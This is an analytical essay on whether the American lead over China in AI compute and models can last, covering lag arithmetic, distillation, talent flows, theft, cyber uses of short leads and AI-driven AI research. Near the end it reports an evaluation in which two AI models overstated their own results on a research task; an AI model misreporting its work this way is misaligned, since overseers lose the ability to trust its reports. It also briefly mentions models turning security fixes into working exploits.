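DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Running a model is easier than training one, but other Chinese companies say they can now do both on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model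 on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* checks against public data.

Chinese developers use foreign chips as well as Huawei's. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) cites estimates that about a third of China's AI computing power comes from smuggled chips and a quarter from rented foreign ones. According to the same article, American officials have approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. If most of these are H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, and Beijing lets the companies take them, they would equal Huawei's entire output for 2026.

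The American lead in compute has lasted much longer than any lead in models. But it comes from Taiwanese factories, Nvidia's designs and export controls, not from reaching some level of AI first. The United States would keep most of that lead even if a Chinese company released the best model next month.

### Why a large compute gap leaves a small model gap

Suppose that developers everywhere get ten times as much out of training each year, through bigger training runs and better methods together. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute will then match today's leader in one year, if it knows the same methods. More generally, with r times less compute, it trails by:

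lag in years = log₁₀ r

| Compute advantage | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | Parrack's figure for a leading American laboratory against a Chinese counterpart | 6.5 months |
| 9 times | Parrack's figure for the two countries | 11 months |
| 26 times | Nvidia's output in 2026 against Huawei's | 17 months |

The tenfold growth is a round number for illustration. If growth were only fivefold, the first lag would be about nine months. At either rate, multiplying the compute advantage adds months to the lag instead of multiplying it, because everyone's training improves so quickly. The first row is the most relevant to models because American companies train them separately and do not pool their chips. The observed gap of about three months is smaller than the lag in that row, which suggests that Chinese developers use their compute more efficiently, learn a lot from American models,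 or do better on tests than in real work.

Compute matters more after training. A company needs chips for every copy of a model it runs, so the country with more chips can put more AI to work. Parrack estimates that even if the two countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for other work. That advantage could matter in a war or in the economy, but it comes from owning and using chips, whether or not the country's model came first.

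### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up in AI is to read published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and developers in both countries have used it since. DeepSeek published the methods behind its R1 model in 2025, so American companies could learn from them. The leading American laboratories now publish much less, but developers who are behind can benefit just from knowing that something works. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid most of the model's reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well.

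Open weights let a follower start from a model that someone else has already trained. In 2023 the Chinese startup 01.AI used the design of Meta's Llama for its first model. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so this route no longer helps China much, and American companies have more to gain from it.

Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, lets a follower learn from closed models as well. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that distillation explains why Chinese models stay only a few months behind. On this view, the lag is the time it takes to copy each new American model, and without copying, the lag might be far longer than seven months.

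A steady lag would also appear if Chinese engineers needed a few months to repeat others' work. Amazon's Ergo is further behind than Moonshot's Kimi, which might mean that distillation helps Moonshot or that Moonshot has better researchers. Distillation probably does shorten the lag, but a developer can copy only models it can access, so distillation cannot show what an unreleased model can do. It helps a follower stay close to the leader but does little to help it overtake.

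People also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI before he joined Tencent, and Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The flow in the other direction is probably larger. Freedom Frequency notes that Chinese researchers go to American laboratories for the pay, the colleagues and the much greater computing power, so hiring may help the leader more than the follower.

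Theft is harder to measure. In 2024 the Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he secretly worked with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The designs in his case would take years to turn into working equipment, but someone who stole a model's weights could use them at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China might take most of it overnight, and adds that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves from a government's spies. But a stolen model still needs chips, so China could erase a lead in models in a day and still run far fewer copies than the United States.

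All these methods raise the value of coming second (B in the RAND model) and so reduce the incentive to accelerate. With them, a leader that speeds up also gives its rival better models to copy, which further weakens the case for accelerating.

### What a few months can be worth

A short lead matters more if its results outlast it. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Those fixes remain in place after competitors catch up. An attacker with the same lead could use it to break into a rival's networks and leave hidden ways back in.

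Chinese open models are already good enough at hacking to make slow software updates dangerous. Epoch AI found that one such model, GLM 5.3, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A six-month lead in cybersecurity is therefore useful to a defender who can fix software quickly, but much less useful to a hospital or water company that takes years to update its systems.

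Anthropic believes that democracies could lock in a commanding lead by 2028, but only if governments tighten controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Its argument implies that an American lead would not last without these policies, both of which would benefit Anthropic.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A short lead could become a long one if AI takes over AI research, as Aschenbrenner expects. More computing power could widen the lead further, because it lets a laboratory run more automated researchers and more experiments. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much computing power as its rival might do research 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is only about the square root of the advantage because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In a year, the faster laboratory would do nearly 23 months of the slower one's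 work, so a lead of three months would grow to almost 14.

Nothing like that has happened, although American companies have had more compute for years. Extra compute may have added less speed than Parrack's estimate suggests, or Chinese companies may have made up the difference by copying. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. Four Chinese laboratories with equal compute would together have slightly more than an American laboratory with 3.5 times as much as each of them.

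An earlier acceleration also did not lengthen the lead. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI ability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 within months, so the new method sped up progress in both countries. But people discovered that method, and it was fairly easy to copy.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI is speeding up its own development. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. If other laboratories are in the same position, a three-month lead is worth about three months of ordinary progress, and the first-mover advantage is small. On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google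 DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may count kinds of help that the October measurements missed, or the situation may have changed since October.

OpenAI's figures suggest a larger advantage. The company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, calculates that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further improvement normally takes much more compute.

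So OpenAI has probably found much better training methods, though the figures do not show whether AI or people found them. The effect on China could be similar either way. If OpenAI keeps the methods secret, Chinese companies will have to rediscover them, hire someone who knows them or steal them, and distillation would give them only some of the benefit. OpenAI ran its test on its own code, so the improvement may be smaller on other text.

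Epoch AI tested the invention of new methods more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method. This suggests that, as of October, AI was better at engineering than at inventing new methods, and that a leader could not yet rely on it to extend its lead. But this was a single test of one kind of invention, so it is a weak basis for predicting even the next year.

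If AI starts to speed up research greatly, a three-month lag could become dangerous even if it grew no longer. With the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. Chinese companies could keep matching each American model three months after its release while the newest American systems remained far more capable than theirs. An American laboratory could widen the gap further by keeping its best models for its own research, but it would lose the revenue from selling them, which helps pay for its chips.
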